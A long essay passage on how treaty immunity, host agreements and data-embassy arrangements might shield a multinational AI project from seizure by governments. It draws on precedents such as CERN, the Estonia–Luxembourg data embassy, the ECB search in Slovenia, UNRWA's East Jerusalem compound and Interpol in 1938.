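A recent dispute over a much simpler technology shows what can happen when two states each hold a part the other needs. Nexperia makes basic chips that carmakers use in enormous quantities. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it, its head office is in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, and its main silicon wafer factories are in Hamburg and Manchester. Workers in China, mostly at a plant in Dongguan, cut and package about 70 percent of its chips.

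On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 for the first time. His order let him block or reverse decisions at Nexperia for up to a year. The ministry said it had found serious failings in how the company was run and feared that Europe would lose important technology. There was also American pressure. Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, was on a US export blacklist, and the day before the order, Washington had extended the list to subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies. A week after the order, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed nearly all of Nexperia's shares under independent management.

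The Dutch state now had a great deal of legal control over Nexperia, but not over its packaging plant in Dongguan. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting its products. The unit told its staff to ignore instructions from the Netherlands, and late that month the head office stopped sending it wafers, saying the unit had not paid. This left the European side with more wafers than it could package, while the Dongguan plant was running out of them. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks. Honda halted a factory in Mexico and cut production elsewhere in North America.

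Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after seven weeks, when China had begun to let exports resume. Dividing the company had not prevented the intervention, but it had made the intervention damaging enough that the minister stepped back. Much of the damage fell on car companies and their workers, who had no say in the dispute. The court's measures were separate from the minister's order and stayed in force. In February 2026 the court kept Zhang suspended and ordered a formal investigation, and Wingtech had still not recovered control of the European half.

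Splitting an AI project between two states might deter a takeover in the same way if, for example, one had the data centres and the other supplied something they needed every week. Supplying chips would give a state less leverage, because a data centre can run for years on the chips it has. Nexperia's experience also suggests that this kind of dependence does not last once the parties quarrel. By the end of 2025 its Chinese unit was arranging to buy wafers from Chinese suppliers, and its head office was turning to its packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines.

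## What treaty immunity grants

A project that moves abroad to escape one government comes under the power of another. The new host can limit that power by promising in a treaty to keep its police, courts and tax officials away. Governments have routinely made such promises to international organisations since the 1940s, including a few that run very large machines in their host countries.

### From founding treaty to domestic law

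CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gained its protection in stages. Twelve European states founded it by treaty in 1953. The revised edition of that treaty, *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1971), gives CERN legal personality, so it can own property and sign contracts in its own name.

Legal personality does not stop anyone from entering an organisation's buildings. CERN needed a host agreement for that, a treaty setting out an international organisation's legal status in a state's territory. It concluded one with the Swiss government, the Conseil fédéral suisse (1955), and another with France in 1965, when it was about to extend its site across the border.

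Police officers and judges follow national law, so the host state must also give its promise effect in that law. ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, signed its host agreement with the French government in November 2007. The French parliament passed a law on it in February 2008, and *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008) published the text two months later. A five-month wait matters more to an AI project than to a construction site, because the project's model might be out of date by the end.

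A host agreement binds only the host state, so one with Switzerland would not restrain a Dutch court or an American export official. Because CERN's people and equipment move all over Europe, it also has a protocol meant to guarantee it equal treatment in all its member states (CERN, 2007). An AI project would need a similar protocol.

### Premises, property and archives

Many host agreements borrow from the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946). Under this convention, UN premises are inviolable, so the host's officials may not enter without consent. The UN's archives and all documents that it owns or holds are also inviolable, wherever they are. Its property is immune from search, requisition (compulsory use by the state), confiscation, expropriation and "any other form of interference" by a government, court or legislature. Nobody can sue the UN unless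 it expressly waives its immunity, and even then a court cannot seize its property to enforce a judgment.

Under the same terms, a state would break the treaty if its soldiers occupied an AI project's data centre or its parliament nationalised the project. An order like the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 would arguably be a breach too, as executive interference with the project's property. The project would also have no shares for a government to take, unless its founders chose to create some.

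The convention also exempts the UN from restrictions on imports and exports of articles for its official use. A similar exemption would let an AI project import chips, and perhaps send a copy of its weights abroad, without a licence from any state that had joined the treaty. The drafters in 1946 did not have to decide whether a file sent electronically is an "article", so a new treaty should mention weights by name.

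CERN's agreement with the Swiss Federal Council is narrower than the UN's. It protects property in almost the same words and requires the Director-General's express consent before any Swiss official enters the premises. But it exempts only publications from import and export restrictions, and a separate regulation deals with customs. A project that copied the agreement would lack the clause it most needs for its chips, which is an exemption from those restrictions for equipment.

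The French agreement defines the protected land more carefully. Taittinger (1972) told the French Senate in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* that inviolability would extend only to CERN's buildings, enclosed land and underground installations. Including underground installations mattered because the new accelerator was to lie about 40 metres below ground.

*Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025) explains that immunity matters only when there are legal proceedings, while inviolability applies at all times and also obliges the host state to protect the place from others. Neither takes the site out of the host's legal system. France and Switzerland agreed in 1965 that each would apply its own laws on its own part of CERN's site. CERN therefore has to respect French law in France, but French officials cannot enforce it on the site by the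 usual means.

### Staff, waivers and disputes

Ordinary UN officials have immunity only for what they say and do in their official capacity. A host state could still arrest an engineer for tax fraud, or on a false charge of it. The Secretary-General and the most senior officials have the full protection of diplomats. An AI project might want that level of protection for the few dozen people who hold its keys or understand its training methods, though a host would probably resist granting it to so many people.

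Staff also need to be able to enter and leave the host country. Switzerland exempted the people CERN calls on from its immigration controls and promised to help them enter, stay in and leave the country, whatever their nationality. Similar terms for an AI project would address the visa threat that Anthropic described in its prospectus, and would give staff a claim against an exit ban like the one China imposed on the founders of Manus.

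Citizens of the host state get less immunity than other staff. CERN's Swiss employees remain liable for military service, except for a short list of people whose functions CERN and Switzerland agree are essential. In a general mobilisation, the Director-General can only request a deferral for the others. A host that wanted an AI project's engineers could therefore call up its own citizens without entering the premises, and a project staffed mainly by those citizens would be the most vulnerable.

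The organisation can waive its own immunity, so the protection depends on who controls the organisation. At CERN, the Council or someone it appoints can waive the laboratory's immunity. The Director-General must waive a staff member's immunity if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm CERN. If a waiver counted as an ordinary decision in MacAskill's proposed project, the United States could use its votes alone to waive the immunity that protected the project from the United States. To prevent this, the founding treaty would have to include waivers among the decisions that need the other founders' consent.

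When the UN and a member state disagree about the convention, they ask the International Court of Justice in The Hague for an advisory opinion, which both must accept as decisive. CERN and Switzerland can take a dispute to a three-member tribunal. Each side appoints one member, and those two choose the president. If they cannot agree, the head of the International Court of Justice chooses. The court and the tribunal can declare that a host broke its promise, but they have no police to undo a takeover.

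A host can also end its promise lawfully. Either CERN or Switzerland can ask to revise their agreement and, if the talks fail, withdraw with two years' notice. The UN convention is harder to leave, because it binds each state that joins it for as long as that state is a UN member, unless a revised convention replaces it.

### The security clauses

CERN's agreements with both of its host states contain a general exception for national security, which the 1946 convention lacks. Under the Swiss agreement, the government keeps its right to take all useful precautions for the country's security. If it thinks it necessary to use this right, it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow to agree on measures to protect CERN's interests. Taittinger describes a French clause that reserves the same right and also obliges CERN to help avoid any harm to France's security.

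A host that wanted to seize an AI project would probably rely on such a clause. The words "nothing in this agreement" seem to cover the bans on entry and expropriation as well, and the government can act before it consults anyone. But a precaution is less than a takeover, and the duty to protect the organisation's interests would make little sense if the host could abolish them. A tribunal could rule on the point, and I would expect it to prefer the narrower reading, but its ruling would come after the host had sent in soldiers.

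CERN's peaceful history is weak evidence that the clause is harmless. CERN does no military work and publishes its results, so a government would gain little by seizing it. The host of an AI project that might decide wars would insist on some security exception, and the other members would fear that exception. They might agree to let the host halt a dangerous operation for a fixed number of days but never remove or copy anything.

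Safety regulation can also give a host state some control over a project that has immunity. In 2010 France, Switzerland and CERN signed a radiation protection agreement that gives the host countries' authorities a formal framework for monitoring the laboratory, according to *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) by ASN, then France's nuclear regulator. ITER's founding treaty goes further and obliges the project to observe French laws on nuclear safety and licensing. In early 2022 ASN held up the assembly of ITER's reactor vessel while it waited for answers about radiation shielding and the weight on the foundations. This did not breach any immunity, because ITER's members had accepted French regulation from the start. States that host advanced AI will probably ask for similar inspections, and there are good reasons to grant them, but a regulator that can withhold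 permission can also stop the project.

### What an American president can take back

In the United States, an international organisation may have to rely on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The Act covers public international organisations in which the country participates under a treaty or an act of Congress, once the President has designated them by executive order. The President can later limit or withdraw any of the immunities based on the organisation's functions, or revoke the designation because the organisation has abused its privileges "or for any other reason".

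The act's immunities are also narrower than the UN's. It protects property from search and confiscation and makes archives inviolable, but it does not ban requisition or "any other form of interference", and it does not separately protect premises. It gives organisations the same immunity from lawsuits that foreign governments have. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), brought by Indian villagers over a coal-fired power station, the Supreme Court held that this means the immunity foreign governments have today, which does not cover many commercial activities. An AI organisation that sold subscriptions to Americans could therefore expect lawsuits from them.

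Presidents have used the power to give an organisation only part of the protection. Ronald Reagan designated Interpol, which connects the world's police forces, in 1983 but withheld the clause that protects property and archives. Barack Obama granted that protection in 2009. The U.S. Code lists eleven outright revocations, from the UN Relief and Rehabilitation Administration to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, all for bodies that had closed or had a successor. Apparently no president has yet revoked a working organisation's designation to get at what it held, but none of these organisations held anything as valuable as a leading AI model.

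A US president can grant legal immunity by signing an order and can withdraw it just as quickly. On 7 January 2026 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw from more than 60 organisations and treaties (McBrien, *Trump Orders U.S. Withdrawal from International Organizations and Treaties*, 2026). Nine days later he granted immunities under the 1945 act to the Board of Peace, which he chairs and which grew out of plans for Gaza (Federal Register, *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization*, 2026).

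An AI project with sites in the United States would therefore want its immunities in a treaty of its own, so that revoking the designation would not remove them. Congress can still override a treaty with a later law, and American courts will apply that law, even though the United States would be breaching its obligations to the other parties.

### Data embassies

Estonia keeps no paper copies of its laws or land register. A wave of cyberattacks in 2007 took down 58 Estonian websites, including those of the government, most newspapers and several banks. The country lost no data, but officials began to think about how the state would function if its data centres were destroyed or occupied. They decided to keep a working copy of its data abroad.

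The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 makes an ordinary embassy's premises and archives inviolable. It is less clear whether a rack of servers in a rented room counts as an embassy. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Laura Kask, a lawyer for the Estonian government, explains that Estonia did not want to be the first to test this in court. So it negotiated a separate treaty with Luxembourg, the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, which the two prime ministers signed in June 2017.

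The treaty applies the old clauses to a server room. The data and information systems that Estonia stores there count as its archives. Luxembourg's police, soldiers and other officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, although they can presume approval in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action and could endanger safety. Luxembourg must protect the room as well as it protects its own facilities. Estonia may use any encryption it likes in its official communications. Either state can end the arrangement with 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg may hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's representative. If nobody can tell who that is, as might happen if an invader installed a new government in Tallinn, Luxembourg must keep them safe until a legal representative appears.

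The treaty gives Estonia less than sovereign territory in Luxembourg, although the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* calls such data centres the sovereign territory of the country that owns the data. Estonia leases the room from Luxembourg, Luxembourg's law fills gaps in the treaty, and Luxembourg can end the arrangement by giving notice, which no state can do with another's territory. Mando Rachovitsa, a lawyer at the University of Nottingham, describes the arrangement as a regime of its own kind, created by treaty, in the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026).

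Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in July 2021. Monaco covers about two square kilometres, so it could not put a backup at the recommended distance of 120 kilometres inside its borders. A twin of its government cloud now runs in Bissen, Luxembourg.

These arrangements have given Luxembourg little reason to seize the data it hosts. It holds only copies, since Estonia and Monaco keep the originals at home, and it has no obvious use for their land registers or tax records. Its treatment of them is some evidence that a host can run such a scheme competently, but almost no evidence that a host would refrain from seizing a model worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

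### The Red Cross agreement

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has more dangerous data, such as the names of prisoners and the medical records of rape survivors, which armies on both sides of a war might want. The ICRC signed its own agreement with Luxembourg in June 2022, and the agreement came into force in September 2023. Raab-Gray and Marelli, who both work for the ICRC, analyse the agreement clause by clause.

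Luxembourg promised to stay out of the ICRC's systems electronically as well as physically. It must not intercept ICRC data in transit or interfere with the systems "by cyber means", which the two lawyers take to include remote access, surveillance and altering data. The protected archives include the servers and software along with the data, and the protection extends to equipment the ICRC rents from a commercial provider. The provider's technicians cannot be forced to disclose what they learned on the job.

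Luxembourg must also tell the ICRC what it knows about cyberattacks that could affect the ICRC's systems, but the agreement does not expressly oblige it to stop them. Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that a host involved closely enough to defend the network might also compromise the organisation's independence. An AI project would face a worse version of this problem, because any government that helped it keep spies out would have to see its defences.

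Another clause concerns the American CLOUD Act and similar laws. If Luxembourg agrees with another state to exchange data for criminal cases, it must make clear that the agreement excludes the ICRC's data. But Luxembourg cannot bind the United States, so an American court could still order an American cloud company to hand over ICRC files. The court might also forbid the company to tell the ICRC, which would then not know to object.

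The two lawyers work for the beneficiary, and courts have not considered some of their broader readings. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether a data centre counts as an organisation's "premises" under older treaties. They think a rented, clearly separate set of servers might count, but space on machines shared with other customers probably would not. The agreement avoids the problem by protecting data centres in a separate clause.

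### Hosting as a business

Some Gulf states want to sell this kind of protection. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* reports that in 2018 Bahrain became the only country with a data embassy law, and that Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025, the first such proposal by a G20 member. Both present themselves as neutral places where others can keep their data. The article questions how much independence they can offer, because the Saudi plans rely on companies such as Nvidia, Google and Oracle.

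The Saudi draft would let a foreign government run a data centre under its own law by agreement with the kingdom. It would also let private operators and cloud customers place their data under the law of an approved foreign country. Bahrain's law similarly puts foreign customers' data under foreign law. These arrangements help a government that wants its own rules to apply abroad, but they do little for a project that fears its home state, because an American laboratory in a Saudi data centre under American law would still have to obey American orders.

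A domestic law is also easier to undo than a treaty, because the state that passed it can repeal it without anyone else's consent, unless it has made a separate agreement with the customer's government. A neutral legal status does not prevent drone attacks like those that affected Amazon in Bahrain in March 2026.

### Why a company cannot simply ask for immunity

A company is formed under one state's law and must obey that state's laws and pay its taxes. Foreign embassies have immunity because states are legally equal, and international organisations have it because several states gave them a task that no single host should be able to obstruct. A company that wants to protect its investors' property has neither justification. If Anthropic moved its headquarters to Geneva, it would have the obligations of an employer under Swiss law.

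The ICRC is a private association under Swiss law, founded in 1863, and its governing assembly consists entirely of Swiss citizens. Yet it has privileges in more than 110 states, because governments gave it duties in the Geneva Conventions and later treaties and came to treat it as the equal of an intergovernmental organisation. This took generations, and the ICRC, unlike an AI company, does not sell anything. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, a Swiss foundation, obtained immunities within a few years, but it had a charitable purpose and the support of many governments. An AI company could obtain similar immunities only if states first wanted it to do something on their behalf.

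The simplest legal form would be a new intergovernmental organisation. Rivals can share one, as the founding text published by ITER (2026) shows. The parties to that text are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Such an organisation could own the weights and the data centres and employ the key staff. MacAskill's project could take this form, but its contractors' own machines and employees would remain under ordinary law. If the home state ordered a contractor to stop work or hand over its files, the contractor would have to choose between obeying a court at home and honouring its contract with the organisation.

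A company can also have treaty protection. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks, has been a company limited by shares since 1930, and private investors held some of the shares until 2001. Switzerland gave it a charter under a treaty with several other governments and promised not to change the charter without their agreement. The charter protects the bank's property from expropriation, requisition, seizure and confiscation in peace and war. Bostrom's investor-owned corporation could in principle have a similar charter, but it would then not be the ordinary company he proposes. Its founders would also have to persuade several governments to give investors a privilege that they normally reserve for public bodies.

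Whatever its form, the treaty should define the project's purpose broadly and precisely enough to cover what the project does. Estonia, for example, may not use its room in Luxembourg for anything incompatible with the agreed purpose. If an AI organisation's treaty mentioned only research, a host could argue that running the model for paying customers, or for a member's army, was not protected.

### An imagined data centre

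Suppose several states create such an organisation and it builds a one-gigawatt data centre in a friendly country. The host agreement follows the best existing models, with the UN's property clause and the Red Cross's protection against cyber interference.

The host's police may enter only when the director invites them. But if the agreement copies the emergency clause from Estonia and Luxembourg's agreement, they may also presume consent when something needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. The drafters had fires in mind, but the wording would also cover a model that had begun to attack outside computers, and a government could sincerely say it had to enter. A better clause would name the emergencies, admit only firefighters and a small agreed team, forbid them to copy or connect anything, and require an observer from another member state on site.

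Electricity supply is the harder problem. Running all year, the centre would use more electricity than Luxembourg. No embassy or archive has ever needed more than a tiny share of its host's supply, and the usual clauses hardly mention electricity. Luxembourg promised Estonia a room in full working condition. In its 1947 agreement on the UN headquarters, the United States promised that in a shortage it would treat the UN's needs as equal to those of its own essential agencies. A host could easily make that promise for an office tower, but it would be much less willing to keep supplying a gigawatt to a foreign-controlled computer while its own hospitals and factories went short.

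Deliberately cutting the site's power would probably violate the ban on interference. The host could make the violation much less clear by citing a grid emergency or a missing permit, or by letting a private utility refuse to renew a contract. Under the Estonian treaty, each side has two months to name an arbitrator, and three months must pass before either can ask the court in The Hague to fill an empty seat. By then a competitor might have released a better model. The weights would survive on their drives, and another site could continue from a recent copy. The host would therefore gain something to bargain with, but not the model itself. Generators and a large fuel store on site would help for days or weeks, and the members could agree in advance on an arbitrator who must rule within 48 hours.

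Whether the weights count as archives depends on the legal text. They clearly would under the Luxembourg agreements, which cover all data on the protected machines. The older treaties refer to "archives" and "documents". Digital files now commonly count, but weights are an unusual kind of document because their owner values them for what they do when run, and nobody can read them for their contents. A host could argue that they are a machine, and therefore property. This would make little difference under the UN convention, because its property clause is also broad. It could matter a great deal under the American act of 1945, where only the protection of archives clearly forbids copying. The act protects property from search and confiscation, but a government that copied the weights over the network and left the original in place could argue that it had confiscated nothing.

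Classifying weights as archives also protects copies held outside the project's premises. Raab-Gray and Marelli cite scholars who think that data held by a contractor still belongs to an organisation's archives if the organisation can access, change, delete or transfer it. By that test, a backup in a rented data centre would stay protected. Protection is less certain for a copy on a spy agency's own servers, because the project no longer controls it. However, while militants held the American embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice found Iran in continuing breach over papers that the Americans no longer held. A state that stole the weights would probably be breaking the treaty for as long as it kept them, but it could still run the model during that time.

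## How immunity has held when a state wanted access

States have broken promises of immunity and found ways around them. None of the cases in this section involved an AI project, and the state usually wanted something much less valuable than a leading model. The cases still give some idea of how fast a government can act and how long an organisation then waits for help.

### Slovenia and the central bank's files

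The closest precedent for copying a model's weights is a police search in Ljubljana. Police suspected staff of Slovenia's central bank, including the governor, of abusing their powers when a Slovenian bank was restructured in 2013. The central bank handed over some documents, but the police thought it was holding others back. On 6 July 2016 the police searched the central bank's building under a court order. They took paper files, everything in the governor's email account, and all electronic documents from 2012 to 2014 on his computers, whatever their content.

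The governor also sat on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) in Frankfurt, and an EU protocol makes the ECB's archives inviolable. The central bank pointed this out during the search and the ECB's president protested the same day, but the police carried on.

According to the judgment in *European Commission v Republic of Slovenia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020), the ECB proposed a way in late July to identify its own documents before anyone read them. The chief prosecutor called the proposal interference in the investigation. By October two Slovenian courts had rejected the ECB's challenge to the search. In November the ECB asked a court in Ljubljana to suspend the copying of the electronic files, and the court ruled that the files were not ECB archives. Investigators copied them between 17 November and 15 December, while an ECB representative was present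 and objected. The police had finished examining the documents by June 2018.

The European Commission sued Slovenia in April 2019 and won on 17 December 2020, almost four and a half years after the search. The judges held that a state breaches inviolability when it takes protected documents unilaterally, and that documents can belong to the ECB's archives even if a national central bank holds them. The Commission could not say which of the seized files were protected. According to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-316/19 Commission v Slovenia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020), the judges inferred from the number of files and the governor's duties that some must have been. That inference would help an AI organisation that knew an intruder had been on its servers but did not know what the intruder had copied.

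Immunity of this kind need not obstruct an honest investigation. Slovenia could have sought access lawfully by asking the ECB to waive the protection, which the ECB had said it would not refuse to do under certain conditions. If the ECB had refused, Slovenia could have applied to the EU's judges.

The ruling obliged Slovenia to comply without delay, and the Commission could have sought a fine if it did not. The Slovenia Times' *EU court rules Slovenia breached inviolability of ECB archives* reports that Prime Minister Janez Janša had already written to ask on what terms the Commission would drop the case. The government evidently cared about the outcome. Few organisations have a stronger legal position than the ECB had, Slovenia accepted the court's authority, and no vital national interest was at stake, yet the police still held the files for years. An AI project with an ordinary host agreement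 would have a weaker court to rely on, and its host would have more to gain from access.

### UNRWA's compound in East Jerusalem

Israel wanted UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, to close. It alleged that some UNRWA employees had taken part in the attacks of 7 October 2023, and that the armed group Hamas had used the agency's premises. UNRWA dismissed nine employees after an internal investigation. In October 2024 the Israeli parliament passed two laws to end the agency's operations, and the government told UNRWA to leave its premises in East Jerusalem by 30 January 2025.

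The UN's 1946 convention, which Israel joined in 1949 without reservations, forbids any interference with UN property. But Israel could empty UNRWA's headquarters in the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood without storming them. Jerusalem Story's *Israel Gets Ever Closer to Eliminating UNRWA*, an article sympathetic to the agency, describes how activists harassed the staff and set fire to the compound, until UNRWA moved its local employees elsewhere in the West Bank. International employees went to Jordan because Israel would not renew their visas.

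In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion "with the utmost urgency". The court delivered it ten months later, on 22 October 2025, as *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (International Court of Justice, 2025). It found by ten votes to one that Israel must respect the inviolability of UN premises, including UNRWA's, even during armed conflict. Israel had argued that UNRWA had forfeited its protection. The court replied that a state with such a complaint must use the procedures in the 1946 convention and may not set its obligations aside on its own assessment. The convention has no general security exception like those in CERN's agreements, and the court did not infer one.

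The General Assembly had asked only what Israel's obligations were, so the judges did not rule on whether Israel had broken them. Israel's foreign ministry said it "categorically rejects" the opinion, according to UN News' *Israel is obliged to let aid flow into Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2025). Less than seven weeks later, on 8 December, Israeli authorities entered the compound. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the entry "a clear violation" in a letter quoted by Middle East Eye. On 12 December the General Assembly endorsed the opinion by 139 votes to 12, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Resolution Endorsing ICJ Opinion on Israel’s Obligations, Including Cooperation with UNRWA* (2025). On 20 January 2026 bulldozers demolished buildings in the compound. In May, Israel's cabinet approved a military museum, a recruitment office and an office for the defence minister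 on the site, Al Arabiya (2026) reported.

UNRWA's vocational training centre at Kalandia, on the northern edge of the city, lasted longer. Israel had made it illegal for electricity and water companies to deal directly with UNRWA, and cut the centre's power in January 2026. The centre kept teaching 350 young men, using a generator. On 25 August Israeli authorities, including security forces, entered the centre and stayed. They allowed the approximately 20 employees inside to leave, according to Xinhua's *UN chief condemns Israeli takeover of UN training center in East Jerusalem* (2026).

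By mid-2026 the agency had obtained no remedy. Human rights organisations challenged the Israeli laws in Israel's Supreme Court in January 2025, but the court had still not ruled. The UN could also seek a second, binding opinion from the International Court of Justice under the disputes clause of the 1946 convention, as Guterres hinted in January 2026. Ardi Imseis, a former legal counsel to UNRWA, told Jerusalem Story that such an opinion would probably go against Israel, and that enforcing it would be up to the UN and its members.

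UNRWA's situation differs from that of an AI project in an ordinary host country. Israel considers East Jerusalem part of its own territory, but the court considers it occupied, and the judges relied on the occupation in their reasoning. They said that the UN's presence on a state's own soil depends on that state's consent. An ordinary host could therefore withdraw its consent and ask an AI organisation to leave, though it would have to respect any notice period and could not keep the machines. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, criticises the judges for not settling whether a host may revoke immunity on its own when it believes an organisation has abused it. A government that accused an AI project of secretly helping its enemies would probably claim that right.

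On the other hand, Israel wanted the agency gone and had little use for most of what it owned. The host of an AI project would want to keep what it seized, so it would have a stronger reason than Israel did to act, and to do so without ten months of warning.

### Vienna, 1938

A state can also take over an organisation through the organisation's own rules. The International Criminal Police Commission, Interpol's predecessor, began work in Vienna in 1923 as a network of national police forces. It operated under its own statutes, without a treaty or host agreement. In 1937 its members decided that whoever headed the federal police in Vienna would also be the commission's president until 1942.

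German troops entered Austria on 12 March 1938. At noon that day, officials summoned the Commission's president, Michael Skubl, to the Austrian chancellery and told him that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the German police, demanded his resignation (Deflem 2002, *The Logic of Nazification*). Skubl was in prison until 1945. Under the 1937 rule, Vienna's police chief was also the Commission's president, so Germany could now choose the president without amending the statutes or raiding the office. Otto Steinhäusl, a Nazi loyalist, took the post in April.

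Steinhäusl died in June 1940. The Commission's secretary general then asked the members to accept Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the German security police. Twenty-seven police officials from 15 states agreed, fewer than the required two-thirds of members. The leadership left out countries it could not reach, treated those that abstained as not opposed, and concluded that it had a majority. Heydrich announced that members had elected him unanimously and that the headquarters would be in Berlin. INTERPOL's *Our history* dates the move to 1941.

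Germany wanted the prestige of leading an international body, and it also got the files. Deflem concludes that international police cooperation under the Nazis was largely an illusion, but the Nazis did use the records, which included an international register of Roma. Nationalfonds' *100 years of Interpol 1923–2023* says that these files reached the Reich Security Main Office, the headquarters of Nazi policing, where they became a basis for deporting Roma and Sinti to concentration camps. In August 1945 the American army found in Berlin records of 18,000 international criminals. The Commission elected new leaders in 1946 and moved to Paris. It had taken eight years and a world war to get the organisation back, and the harm done with the files could not be undone.

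The other members were slow to react, since a takeover that follows the rules gives outsiders no obvious moment to object. The United States authorised its own membership of the Commission in June 1938, three months after the annexation, because the paperwork was already under way. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, still called the Commission an "independent entity" in 1939 and did not stop all correspondence with it until December 1941.

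A modern treaty would have made it unlawful to arrest Skubl for his work as president, but it would not have stopped Germany from appointing his successor. An AI organisation would have the same weakness if its charter reserved a key post for an official of the host state, or let a host-controlled majority choose the director. The director can usually invite the police in, and so can lift the protection without breaking any agreement.

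### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The Netherlands has kept its agreement as host of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and has not searched the court's offices or arrested its judges. The court's trouble comes from the United States, which is not a member and does not want it to prosecute Americans or Israelis. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on the court's officials, and by the end of that year his administration had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors.

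These sanctions freeze a person's assets in the United States and bar American people and companies from providing services to that person. They also affect life in Europe, because many banks and technology firms are American or depend on American business. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email account and that his bank accounts in Britain were blocked. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself, but the court decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

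The agreement with the Netherlands did not help, because it binds only the Netherlands. The court had no quick remedy elsewhere either. When the first Trump administration sanctioned Khan's predecessor, Fatou Bensouda, in September 2020, the measure lasted until the following April, when President Biden lifted it after winning the election.

At the end of 2025 the sanctions had not given Washington control of the court. The warrants still stood, and the judges were still hearing cases. A court can work with borrowed laptops and a new email provider, but an AI project needs chips, cloud services, software updates and foreign customers. A comparable order against its director and chief engineers could cut off many of these within a day, as the directive of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's users. To guard against that, the project would need a treaty that its main suppliers' governments had also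 signed.

### A narrower reading in Washington

An organisation can lose some of its immunity even when no government is trying to get what it holds. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, agreed to lend $450 million for a coal-fired power station in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 2015, local fishermen and farmers sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters, over damage to their water, air and fishing grounds. Lower courts dismissed the case because the appeals court in Washington had held since 1998 that the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gave international organisations virtually complete immunity from lawsuits.

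In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) the Supreme Court disagreed, by seven votes to one. The act ties organisations' immunity to that of foreign governments. In 1945 foreign governments were generally immune from lawsuits in American courts, but they had since lost much of that protection. The ruling meant that organisations lost it too, although Congress had not changed the clause that covers them. The executive branch, which had helped to found the IFC, argued on the villagers' side.

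The immediate effect was small. Lower courts dismissed the villagers' case again, this time because most of the conduct at issue had occurred in India, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear it a second time. Still, the IFC had spent seven years in litigation that it had expected to end at the first hearing. In his dissent from the Court's earlier ruling, Justice Stephen Breyer worried that exposure to lawsuits would hamper organisations that many countries had set up together.

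An AI organisation in the United States could survive losing some lawsuits from users or publishers, but American courts also make the parties disclose documents before trial, which is a greater danger. The act still protects archives, but the organisation might have to defend that protection repeatedly, for training data, internal test results and perhaps the weights themselves. It could avoid this through its founding treaty, which, as Chief Justice John Roberts noted, can grant more immunity than the act does. The UN's convention does this, and American courts will respect such a clause. The villagers could sue the IFC because its charter had none.

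### Hosts that kept their promises

Most hosts have never done anything like this. Switzerland has respected CERN's immunity since 1955, and the United States has hosted the UN in New York since the 1940s despite many bitter quarrels. Dozens of other organisations have operated for decades in cities such as Geneva, Vienna and Nairobi without a police raid.

Treaties work for everyday purposes. If a local tax inspector demands CERN's payroll, or a dismissed employee asks a Geneva court to freeze its bank account, the foreign ministry can write to the inspector or the judge, who has no reason to fight the national government over it. Immunity is effective when the official who might breach it answers to someone who wants to honour it. In Slovenia, by contrast, the police and prosecutors pressed ahead, and the national courts did not stop them. It probably also mattered that the files were on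 a national official's laptop, where they did not look like another institution's property. An AI organisation would do better to keep its weights on its own clearly marked machines than on a contractor's.

Immunity has also sometimes held when a government wanted something. In 1987 the US Congress ordered the closure of the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission to the UN in New York. The Justice Department went to court in March 1988 to enforce the law. In June a federal judge ruled that the mission could stay because Congress had not clearly said it meant to override the 1947 agreement on the UN headquarters. The government did not appeal. The lawsuit took about three months, and the mission was still open when the ruling came. But closing a small diplomatic office was not essential to the government, and Congress could have overridden the agreement with a clearer law.

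CERN's peaceful record is weak evidence that immunity would protect a much more valuable asset. CERN has little that a government would want to seize, and Switzerland benefits from hosting it. In the rough formula for seizure, the host's gain (*G*) is close to zero and the value of leaving the project alone (*K*) is large. Switzerland would keep away even if it lost nothing by breaking the treaty (*C* = 0), so seventy years of good behaviour do not show how much the treaty contributed. Testing that would require hosts with a high *G*, and there have been few.

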